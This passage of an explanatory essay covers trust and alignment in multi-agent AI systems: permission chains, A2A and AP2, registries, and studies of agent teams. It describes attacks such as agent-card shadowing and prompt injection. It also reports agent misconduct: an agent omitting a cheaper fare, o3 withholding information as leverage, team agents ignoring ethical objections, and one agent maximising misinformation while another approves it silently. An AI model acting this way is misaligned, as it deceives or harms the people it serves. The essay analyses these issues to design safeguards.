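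This approach limits what an agent can do, whatever its goals are. It checks an agent's authority instead of accepting a claim that the authority was inherited, but it doesn't give the agents a common goal or ensure that their reports are true.

### Who is asking, and what it may do

Authentication establishes which agent sent a request, and authorisation determines whether that agent may do what it asks. The planner can verify that a message came from the airline's agent and still have no reason to let that agent charge a card.

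An organisation can also know which of its agents acted without knowing for whom. Reid and colleagues give three causes: several people share one account, an agent serves several people without recording which of them each task is for, or the records don't link the agent to anyone. They point out that mature standards exist to fix all three. They advise organisations to give every agent, and every copy of an agent, its own identifier, link it to a named owner, and manage its permissions in the system that already controls employees' access.

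Under least privilege, each agent gets only the permissions its current task needs. The search agent can read airline websites but not the traveller's card number. The payment agent can charge the card but not browse the web. Its permission can be limited further, for example to one charge to one airline within the next ten minutes, so that anyone who tricks it can get only that charge.

Agents also pass work on to each other. To keep permissions from growing along the way, each agent can pass on only permissions that it has itself. If Pₖ is the set of actions open to the agent at step k, and R is the set that this agent wants to allow the next one, the next agent receives

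Pₖ₊₁ = Pₖ ∩ R,

which contains only actions that are in both sets. No agent in the chain can therefore end up with a permission that the traveller didn't grant at the start. Reid and colleagues recommend this narrowing together with a new check at every privileged action, because an approval may have lapsed during a delay or a handoff.

### One booking, step by step

In the travel booking, a chain of signed permissions could work like this:

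1. The traveller grants the planner one seat from Melbourne to Sydney that lands before nine on Tuesday, for up to $500. The grant expires on Monday evening.
2. The planner allows the airline's agent to quote fares and hold a seat, but not to charge for one.
3. The airline's agent offers a flight for $420.
4. The planner allows the payment agent to pay the airline $420 once for that flight, and attaches the traveller's grant.
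5. The payment agent checks both grants before it pays. The signatures must be valid, the planner must have received the permission it is passing on, and its grant must be no wider than the traveller's. The charge must match, and neither grant may have expired or been used up.

A conventional program can make all these comparisons. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), which proposes a trust protocol for agents, credits Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues with identifying the weakness of leaving security procedures to an LLM alone. A web page might convince a model that a payment is urgent, but $550 would still exceed a $500 limit.

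If the airline's agent asks the payment agent for $420 directly, the request fails because the airline's agent only has permission to give quotes and place holds. A request for the $40 seat-holding fee also fails because the traveller approved a flight, not a fee. If she wants to see the fare before anyone pays, her grant can require her signature on the final price.

Narrowing each agent's grant doesn't limit what the agents can spend in total. If the planner gives two booking agents $500 each, each grant is within the traveller's limit, but together the agents could spend $1,000. The payment agent therefore needs to track total spending against the traveller's original grant.

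The airline's agent also shouldn't see the whole chain. If it learns that the traveller will pay up to $500, it has a good reason to quote $499. The planner should send it only the permission to quote, and send the traveller's grant only to the payment agent.

Cancelling a permission is harder than granting one. Suppose the planner has started a helper agent to watch for cheaper fares, and the travel company then shuts the planner down. Reid and colleagues warn that the helper may keep running with nobody in charge of it. They recommend that shutting down an orchestrator also stop the agents it started, and that each of those agents have a time limit in case the shutdown signal never arrives. Checking permissions only at the start of a long task isn't enough, because withdrawing a permission has to interrupt the agents that are using it.

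### What A2A establishes

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard, originally from Google, that lets agents with different owners exchange tasks. An agent that accepts tasks publishes an agent card, a file that gives its name, skills, address and login requirements. The planner could find the airline's card at a standard location on the airline's website or in a catalogue, or the planner's programmer could enter the address by hand.

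The table summarises version 1.0 of A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*. The client is the program or agent that sends a task, and the remote agent receives it.

| Part of the standard | What version 1.0 requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent card | Remote agents must provide one | Whether the description is true |
| Card signature | Optional, though clients should verify at least one before trusting a card | Whether the signer deserves trust |
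| Encrypted connection | Mandatory in production, and clients should check the remote agent's certificate | What the agent does with the messages |
| Authentication | Remote agents must authenticate every request | How a client gets its credentials |
| Authorisation | Remote agents must check every request | Which rules they apply |

A signature on the card protects against shadowing, which *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes as copying a trusted card and changing only the address, so that the client sends its work to the attacker. A client that checks the signature would notice the change, but the check often has to be switched on. In the agent framework AG2, for example, signing a card and verifying one are separate options, according to AG2's *Card Signing*.

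An attacker can also sign its own card. The signature may include a web address where the client can find the key, and a client that accepts any key it finds there confirms only that the card was signed with that key. Ghumare explains that the client must decide separately whether to give work to the organisation behind the key. A card with a valid signature can still be unsafe to read, because its descriptions can contain a prompt injection.

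A2A's authentication rules suit companies that already deal with each other. The airline can give the travel company credentials when they sign their distribution agreement. But A2A doesn't define how a planner should obtain credentials for an unfamiliar agent it finds on the web.

A2A also leaves each agent to set its own authorisation rules, so the travel company would have to add the chain of grants itself. Each message has one of two roles, "user" or "agent", and in the A2A Protocol examples, every message from the client has the "user" role. The client may be an agent, so an LLM that receives the message can mistake a planner's idea for a traveller's instruction, much as a LangChain subagent can.

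In A2A, a remote agent that lacks approval can pause a task and mark it as needing authorisation. The client can then pass the question up to its own client until it reaches a person. The payment agent could use this to ask the traveller about a fare. If the answer includes a password or an access token, it should go straight to the agent that asked, through a secure channel outside the conversation, because otherwise every agent in the chain may be able to read it. Under two further rules that Ghumare reports, the pause doesn't by itself authorise anything, and a credential obtained during one pause doesn't automatically cover later messages.

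A2A does not cover payments. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a separate standard from Google, PayPal and others, uses a "mandate" similar to the traveller's signed grant. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes the mandate as a signed credential that can record a spending limit, the contents of the cart and whether a person was present. The agent never handles the card details directly. A mandate proves that the traveller authorised the purchase, but not that the planner made a good choice.

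### Six grounds for trust

Hu and Rong compare six models of trust between agents and ask how A2A, AP2 and similar protocols combine them.

| Model | Basis for trust | Main weakness | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | A verifiable credential, usually from a third party | The issuer may be careless, or the credential out of date | Identity and qualifications at first contact |
| Claim | The agent's description of itself | Nobody has verified it | Finding candidates, and facts that change quickly |
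| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of what the agent did | It is costly and needs a task with a checkable specification | Individual high-impact steps |
| Stake | A deposit that the agent loses if it misbehaves | Someone has to detect the misbehaviour, usually afterwards | Open settings where new identities are cheap |
| Reputation | Feedback from earlier partners | An agent can build up a good record and then cheat | Ranking agents, and qualities that are hard to verify |
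| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can do | Strict limits block useful work, and loose ones leave gaps | Any agent that takes actions |

A brief, such as a certificate that an agent belongs to the airline, describes the agent. A proof describes what the agent did, though it can involve signatures just as a brief can. For example, a tamper-evident log of the pages a search agent opened would have shown that the agent never opened the second page of fares. The log wouldn't show whether an agent that did open the page read the fares correctly.

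A2A relies mainly on claims and constraints, with briefs in the form of certificates and login tokens. AP2 adds proof of consent. Hu and Rong conclude that no single model is enough and that the requirements should rise with the possible harm. Claims and any available briefs are enough for public, read-only queries. Small, reversible payments need signed approval, narrow permissions and a small deposit. For actions with serious consequences, they want proofs or several independent validators, and a deposit that matches the worst possible loss. Life-critical work also needs human control and limits that nobody can override.

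Hu and Rong compare the combinations by reasoning rather than experiment, so they don't show how many attacks each would stop. Their emphasis also shifts. In their summary they make proof and stake the basis for important actions, but in their guidelines they call least privilege non-negotiable for LLM agents. The travel booking supports the guidelines, because a $500 limit works even if nobody detects that an agent cheated, while a deposit deters cheating only if somebody does.

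### Keeping agents apart

Permissions limit an agent's actions, but other agents' messages can still influence which permitted action it takes. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to limit that influence. It covers five boundaries, between an agent and its users, its tools, the execution of its decisions, other agents, and the outside environment. The paper argues that a message between agents should be "a bounded contribution" and should not control the agent that receives it.

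The travel company could put a small program between the planner and the airline's agent. The program would pass on only a flight number, a fare, an arrival time and a deadline for the hold. This would block a sentence telling the planner to pay a fee, but not a false fare or an invented deadline, because those fit the expected format.

The filter would also discard a useful warning that fog often delays the flight. The company could add a field for comments, but then arbitrary text could reach the planner again.

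Memory needs similar separation. If all agents write to one shared memory, an entry from an outside agent may affect a payment weeks later. The damage is then hard to undo because other agents may already have relied on the entry. Jing and colleagues suggest that divided memory, separate privileges and monitoring how messages spread may stay effective longer than filtering prompts. They base this on a review of other researchers' designs, not on a comparative test.

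### Registries and deposits

Two companies with a contract can give each other a list of their agents, but agents with no prior relationship need a shared record of identities. A central provider could keep this record, and *Trust Without Trusting* describes SAGA, a system of this kind, as strong within one administrative domain. However, everyone has to trust the provider, which competing companies may not want to do.

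A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so that no single party can rewrite it. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, uses three registries. The first gives each agent a lasting identifier linked to its card, the second collects feedback, and the third records checks by outside validators. A validator may, for example, repeat the agent's computation, and it often puts down a deposit that it can lose for reporting dishonestly.

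The case for such registries is that independent companies share no identity system, permission rules or audit records. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* that a blockchain can turn identities, permissions and commitments into records that all of the companies can verify.

A blockchain might even help with the $350 flight that the airline's agent didn't mention. Suppose the airline has to record a fingerprint of its full fare list on the blockchain every minute. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if any fare changes. The airline can keep the list private, but if an auditor later asks for it, the airline can't delete the $350 flight without creating a mismatch. This works only if the list was complete in the first place. An auditor that both companies trust could also store the fingerprints in an ordinary database, so the blockchain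 is mainly useful when the companies can't agree on an auditor.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a blockchain can't determine whether an agent reasoned correctly, whether its information is true or whether an action is safe. Hu and Rong add that using one costs money and takes time, that public records can expose private business, and that colluding validators or fake raters can corrupt the registries. The protection is also optional unless the other party insists on it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that found many registrations but little activity, with the fuller records concentrated in a small group of agents. Registration is therefore weak evidence that an agent has done any work or done it well.

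It is also difficult to decide how large a deposit should be. Suppose a booking agent puts down $1,000 and then sells seats that don't exist for $420 each. If someone catches it after the first sale, it loses more than it gained. If it can make ten sales before anyone notices, it collects $4,200 and loses $1,000. The deposit therefore has to cover every booking the agent could fake before someone catches it. An honest agency with 1,000 open bookings would have to lock up $420,000, which a large company can afford much more easily than a small one. And an attacker who mainly wants to cause damage may not mind losing the money.

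### Who can apply each control

In a federated system, where several organisations share agreed rules, no single company can implement all the necessary controls. Reid and colleagues group the controls by who can implement them, and the table lists some of the main ones.

| Who can act | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Each company, for its own agents | Minimise permissions, filter messages, and rephrase them so that hidden instructions are less likely to survive |
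| The companies together, by agreement | Define shared terms, decide how to resolve disputes, and take part in joint tests and simulated attacks |
| Whoever runs the shared infrastructure | Enforce message formats, and provide common identities, a test environment and monitoring |

Agents that use the same message format can still interpret a message differently. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent orders 18 units of coffee for 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads the order as 18 crates on 3 July. In the travel booking, the airline might use "authorised" to mean that the bank has approved the card, while the travel company uses it to mean that the traveller has approved the purchase. The companies have to settle the meaning in their agreement, because a program that checks the format will accept either one.

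They also have to settle it before the payment, because the travel company can't reverse the transaction by itself once the airline has the money.

In an open environment, which has no such agreement, an owner can still restrict its agent, for instance by letting it compare public fares but never pay or share personal data. The safety of a general-purpose agent that deals freely with strangers depends partly on public infrastructure and collective action, such as standards for agent identity. No single owner can supply these, and Reid and colleagues point policymakers to the gaps that neither companies nor voluntary groups can close.

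A company can sometimes bring an outside agent under common rules. Reid and colleagues treat a customer's agent as part of a federated system if the customer is trusted and has accepted the company's terms, but they treat an unauthenticated customer's agent as part of the open environment. The travel company could require travellers' personal agents to log in and accept its terms before filing claims. The company would then have someone to hold responsible, but the agent of a customer who is likely to ignore the terms would still belong in the open environment.

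### When every check passes

Hu and Rong write that "proofs guarantee integrity, not alignment". The airline's agent can leave out the $350 flight and still pass every check, because its card, login and permission to quote are valid and the $420 fare is within the traveller's limit.

The limit still caps the overpayment at $150. Because the airline's identity is verified, the travel company knows which airline to complain to if it later discovers the omission.

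A permitted action can also do harm when no information is false or missing. Suppose another travel company's agent has permission to hold seats. It holds the last 50 seats on a flight and lets every hold expire. The airline loses the sales even though its rules allowed each hold. A limit on the number of holds would prevent this, but only if someone anticipates the problem.

Verification also doesn't detect a change in the agent's behaviour. An agent's credentials remain valid after it reads a prompt injection or its owner replaces the model. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* recommends that an agent's identity include its software version and permitted tasks as well as its operator. A new version could then require a new review, though a prompt injection wouldn't change the version number.

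### What the checks cost

Comparing a charge with a limit takes almost no computation, so the payment agent can do it every time. Choosing the limit is harder. Suppose the cheapest suitable fare is equally likely to be anywhere between $300 and $500. With a $500 limit, the traveller never has to approve an exception, but a dishonest agent could overcharge her by $100 on average. With a $400 limit, half of the trips cost more than the limit and need her approval. On the other half, the agent could overcharge her by $50 on average without asking.

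Those approvals take time. If the hold on a seat lasts ten minutes and the traveller is asleep, she loses the seat. People who receive many requests may also start to approve them without reading them, so a company that asks about everything may get less protection than one that asks only about a few important payments. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest handling low-risk, reversible actions automatically and saving human review for expensive, unusual or irreversible ones.

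Someone also has to issue credentials, renew them, and withdraw them quickly when an agent changes or misbehaves. Early versions of AP2 depend on lists of approved participants. Hu and Rong expect these lists to slow newcomers and give more power to the platforms that keep them. Cryptographic proofs can be slow to produce, so it makes sense to use them only for a few important steps.

Tight limits also make agents less useful. Organisations often restrict an agent until it fits a conventional risk assessment, which, according to Reid and colleagues, leaves mostly narrow, procedural tasks. If the airline cancels the traveller's flight early on Tuesday morning, a planner with permission for one booking can't buy her a replacement until she wakes up and approves it. She could have allowed one rebooking in advance, but then a false cancellation notice might lead the planner to buy a second seat.

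## Whether a group of aligned agents is itself aligned

Even if a travel company writes every agent's prompt, limits its permissions and tests it separately, the agents can together produce a booking the traveller doesn't want. This happened when the planner and the search agent each added a half-hour margin, although both were aligned with her. The composition claim, that a group is aligned if each of its members is, therefore matters even to an owner that deals with no outside agents.

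### The missing premise

When every agent pursues the principal's goal, the group does too only if the agents also share the information they need, check one another's work, and assign every part of the goal to some agent. The argument that aligned agents form an aligned group, because the group acts only through them, depends on these conditions. Programmers who rely on that claim rarely state them.

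Suppose eight agents each write one component of a hospital's software, and every component passes its tests. The requirement that the system not send a seriously ill patient home doesn't belong to any one component. If no agent has the job of testing the whole system, all eight can finish without finding out that it violates this requirement.

A larger team has more chances to notice such a problem. If a single agent would test the complete system 90 percent of the time, a team of nine could match that rate with each member independently testing it only 23 percent of the time. But if each member relies on the others and tests it only 5 percent of the time, the chance that anyone tests it falls to 37 percent.

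### What gets lost between agents

Cemri and colleagues (2025) examined records of 1,642 runs from seven frameworks and identified 14 types of failure. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) lists their three broad categories as system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of the result. "Misalignment" here means miscoordination, such as failing to ask for clarification, which can occur even when agents have the same aims.

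*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies these categories to its own runs and reports a share of 32.3 percent for misalignment between agents. Withholding information accounts for only 0.8 percentage points of this, and ignoring another agent's input accounts for 1.9. Another 7.4 points come from agents drifting from their task. An agent can also do this alone, so the total overstates the harm of working in a group.

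In controlled experiments for *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 32 kinds of puzzle that one copy of a model could usually solve with all the facts. They then split the facts between two copies that had to talk to each other. The weakest models' success rates fell by about half, and stronger models' rates fell less. Pairs that failed were more likely to have invented facts, failed to ask for missing ones, failed to combine what they knew, or accepted an answer without working it out again.

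Adding four instructions to the prompt, one against each of these mistakes, recovered about 38 percent of the loss. When the instruction to work the answer out again was removed, the remaining three recovered only about 10 percent. A programmer can therefore supply part of the missing premise by writing it into the prompt, at least for two agents solving artificial puzzles.

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of one model different pieces of information, and each copy needed pieces from the others to complete its tasks. The agents lost nothing by sending a piece, and all had instructions to maximise the group's revenue. The table shows the number of completed tasks as a percentage of the number a simple, fully cooperative program completed. In the last two columns, a program took over either the requests for information or the replies.

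| Model | Agents do everything | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

OpenAI's o3 did far worse on the tasks than the weaker o3-mini. Across the eight models tested, capability didn't predict cooperation, though eight are too few to rule out a connection. When a program sent the replies, o3 did nearly as well as possible, so it understood the tasks. In 39 percent of its private notes, it planned to withhold information or use it as leverage, although nobody had told it to bargain.

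Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3-mini and GPT-5 mini also withheld information. The evidence for o3-mini is weaker, because it answered 95 percent of requests when the agents did everything themselves. Its performance fell when a program made the requests, which withholding alone doesn't explain. The large number of automatic requests may have caused other problems.

The composition argument assumes that each agent pursues the goal in its instructions, but o3 agents with the same instructions didn't all do so. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information shared raised o3's result from 17 to about 49 percent, so incentives can matter even among agents with the same owner.

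### One agent and a team on the same task

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of agents with single agents on ten consulting proposals and two software projects. In each task, an unethical choice could help the business. One client, for example, wanted to raise a bank's profits, something a real lender had done through discriminatory loans.

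Teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 served the business better than a single agent did, but scored lower on ethics. On the consulting proposals, only 22 percent of the ethics gap came from single agents refusing more often, which earned a perfect ethics score. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams gave single agents an average ethics score of 0.72 and teams 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1.

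The run records show how aligned members can fail to correct the others. When some agents in the consulting teams objected to a proposal, the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent devised a way to recommend as much misinformation as possible and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method, but approved the request without mentioning the conflict.

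In these experiments, "aligned" means that the model behaves well when it works alone, so strictly they test whether that good behaviour carries over to working in a team. An owner who tests each agent separately relies on it carrying over. One could still object that the agent promoting misinformation wasn't aligned, and that its team therefore isn't a counterexample to the claim that a group of aligned agents is itself aligned.

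The gap also depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared on the consulting and medical tasks but stayed the same on the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with GPT models. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores with or without a team, and GPT-5 mini struggled even to send emails in the right format.

### Software for a hospital and a news site

An overlapping group of researchers then looked for the cause and tested remedies in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026). They used five Claude models. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, and none was told to work against the others.

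In the medical task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

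In the news task, agents wrote a program to recommend 50 articles out of 90. They had to attract five million views and keep misinformation to 5 percent of the list. These goals also conflicted, because misinformation tended to attract more views.

In both tasks, the team had a project manager, who divided the work into eight parts, and eight coders, who couldn't message one another. The table shows how many percentage points safer the single agent's programs were than the team's. Safety means the share of sepsis cases caught in the medical task and the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation in the news task. Each model and arrangement typically had about 30 runs.

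| Model | Medical task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 16.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 13.8 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on the medical task and the smallest on the news task. A good result on one task therefore doesn't show that a team is safe on another, and using a more capable model doesn't reliably close the gap.

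The comparison treats the single agent's choice as the right one. This is reasonable when a missed case is fatal, but the owner had also asked for low costs, and the teams' programs usually did better on that goal. An owner who cared more about cost might have preferred a team's program.

The consulting tasks compared a single consultant with a flat team of eleven agents and a hierarchy of twelve, in which a partner delegated through four managers. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each proposal from 1 to 7 on principles from Claude's constitution. Teams running Opus 4.1 scored clearly lower than the single agent. With Opus 4.7 and prompts that put business first, the flat team scored 0.81 points lower than the single agent and the hierarchy 0.95 lower. The gaps were smaller with the other models.

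These consulting results are less certain because many runs produced no proposal or had no score. With Opus 4.7 and the business-first prompts, this affected 81 of the single agent's 150 runs. Srinivasan and colleagues still found a gap of 0.5 to 0.7 points when they kept only the four scenarios with complete data.

### When no agent is responsible for the whole

People are less likely to help in an emergency if others are present, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. To see whether something similar happened in the software teams, Srinivasan and colleagues used a model to check, from each run's records, whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, seen it cause harm, and tried to fix it.

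Teams showed these three behaviours less often than single agents did. On the medical task, the single agent's average advantage was 24.1 percentage points. It fell to 3.9 points after a statistical adjustment for the behaviours, so they account for 84 percent of the advantage. On the news task, they account for only 16 percent, and that share wasn't statistically significant.

Diffusion of responsibility therefore explains one task much better than the other. Even on the medical task, the 84 percent doesn't prove a cause, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random. The model that labelled the records also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each positive label with a quotation.

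The coders also had a good reason to stay within their own parts, because agents that change things outside their assigned work can cause different problems. Choudhury and colleagues found that agents with separate tasks helped one another outside the agreed workflow, in ways that sometimes disadvantaged others.

### Remedies that worked and remedies that didn't

The most reliable remedy combined two changes. The manager named one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to edit any file. Before dividing the work, the manager also wrote a safety specification and gave it to all the coders. The table shows the average gain in safety, in percentage points, over a team with neither change.

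| Arrangement | Medical task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Safety lead only | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Specification only | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

On the medical task, the safety lead restored much of the testing and fixing that the team had neglected. The specification hardly changed how often agents tested the program, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made agents more cautious in their own parts. With both changes, teams came close to the single agent's results on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6.

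The averages don't show how unreliable the group chat was. On the medical task, the chat improved safety by 54 points with Mythos Preview but lowered it by about 3 with Opus 4.6.

Adding reviews didn't reliably fix the problem either. The researchers tried pairing each coder with a reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everything, and they told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Neither telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety nor requiring coders to report concerns to the manager was more reliable.

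In the consulting teams, an independent ethics lead with authority over the other agents raised Opus 4.1's ethics score above the single agent's, and adding a written specification raised it further. All these results come from Claude models, so the remedies may work differently with other models.

Letting a safety lead edit every file conflicts with the principle of least privilege. The lead is responsible for the whole system, so it needs broad access, but that access also means a mistake or prompt injection can do more damage. An owner could reduce this risk by letting the lead test everything but requiring approval before it changes another agent's work. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test this arrangement.

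### Copies of one model

Agents that run on the same model may also have trouble checking each other's work. Reid and colleagues warn of "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs, and of conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently. Both can occur when one organisation controls every agent.

A shared blind spot weakens review as well as majority votes. Suppose a reviewer normally catches 80 percent of an author's mistakes, but half of those mistakes come from a blind spot both agents share. The reviewer then catches only 40 percent. Running the reviewer on a different model from the author might help.

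An agent may start with the right answer and abandon it to conform with the other agents. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which peer critique suppressed a correct minority view. Having agents record their answers before they see any others would at least preserve evidence of the disagreement.

### Giving agents opposed roles

If agents agree too readily, an owner could give them reasons to disagree. Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026), in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, describe a financial analysis system that their company, Isotopes AI, built this way. The agents all work for the same user, but a planner pushes for completeness, the agents that do the work push for a practical solution, and critics push for correctness.

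The planner states in advance what a successful result must contain, and the user approves the plan. Critics can then reject work that doesn't meet these criteria, and the agents that produced it must try again. The critics run on models from different companies than the agents they check, so the two should be less likely to miss the same errors.

Of 522 sessions with real users, 130 passed every critic on the first attempt. Critics sent work back in the other 392, and users eventually accepted the result in 351 of those. The overall success rate was 92.1 percent, but that includes the roughly one quarter of sessions that needed no correction.

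The real benefit is hard to estimate from these numbers. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues treat all 392 sessions as containing errors, but they couldn't measure how often a critic rejected correct work. Users may also have accepted results with errors they didn't notice. The retries accounted for 38.6 percent of the computing credits used in those sessions.

Researchers compared the team of rivals with a single agent on matching nine invoices to a company's expenses, a task with a known answer. The team was right in 18 of 20 trials, and the single agent in 6 of 10. When the researchers asked the single agent to check five answers it had got right, it changed three to wrong ones. Separate critics may well have been better than self-checking here, but the trials were few and covered only one task.

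Opposed roles provide the missing checks best when the critics know what to look for, such as an invoice without a number. The critic that compared the finished result with what the user wanted did much less well, fixing 7 of the 48 sessions that still had problems after the earlier checks. According to Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, fixing the remaining errors required information that no critic had, such as what the user meant by an ambiguous request.

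A responsibility can also still be left out of every role. If the plan omits a safety requirement, each critic can do its job properly and still approve an unsafe result. The user might notice the omission when approving the plan, but then the check comes from the user rather than the agents.

### A manager who can order revisions

Another approach gives one agent authority over the rest. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, tested this by having a flat team and a hierarchical team each write a report on each of 43 laptops, using the same data. Both teams had a researcher, analyst, writer, critic and manager, with the same models in the same roles. The flat team's manager could only comment, while the hierarchical team's manager could reject work and order up to two revisions.

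Five models rated the flat teams' reports slightly more useful, with an average of 4.72 on a five-point scale against 4.62 for the hierarchical teams' reports. The hierarchical teams also used 51.5 percent more tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Two people compared 20 pairs of reports and chose the flat team's 21 times out of 39, which is too close to even to confirm the models' ratings.

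The hierarchical teams' first drafts were much like the flat teams' reports, and the difference appeared only after revisions. When the manager ordered changes, the writer typically kept about 88 percent of the draft and added words such as "may" and "could". The revised reports were more cautious but no more accurate. There was little to correct, since 85 of the 86 reports listed all the laptop's specifications correctly.

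Agachan and colleagues conclude that authority helps when a manager can verify the work and harms when the manager can only give opinions. They tested only the second case, and measured the quality of reports rather than their safety. But the safety lead's success in the medical task fits their conclusion, because that agent could run the complete program, see which patients the program missed, and fix the code itself.

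The travel company's doubled margin shows that opposed roles and authority are not enough without the right information. The planner had asked for flights that land by 8:30, and the search agent offered one that lands at 7:50. A critic that compared the offer with the planner's request would approve it, and a manager that saw only those two messages would have no reason to order another search. To find the $350 flight that lands at 8:20, an agent would need the traveller's original request and the list of flights the search agent had ruled out.
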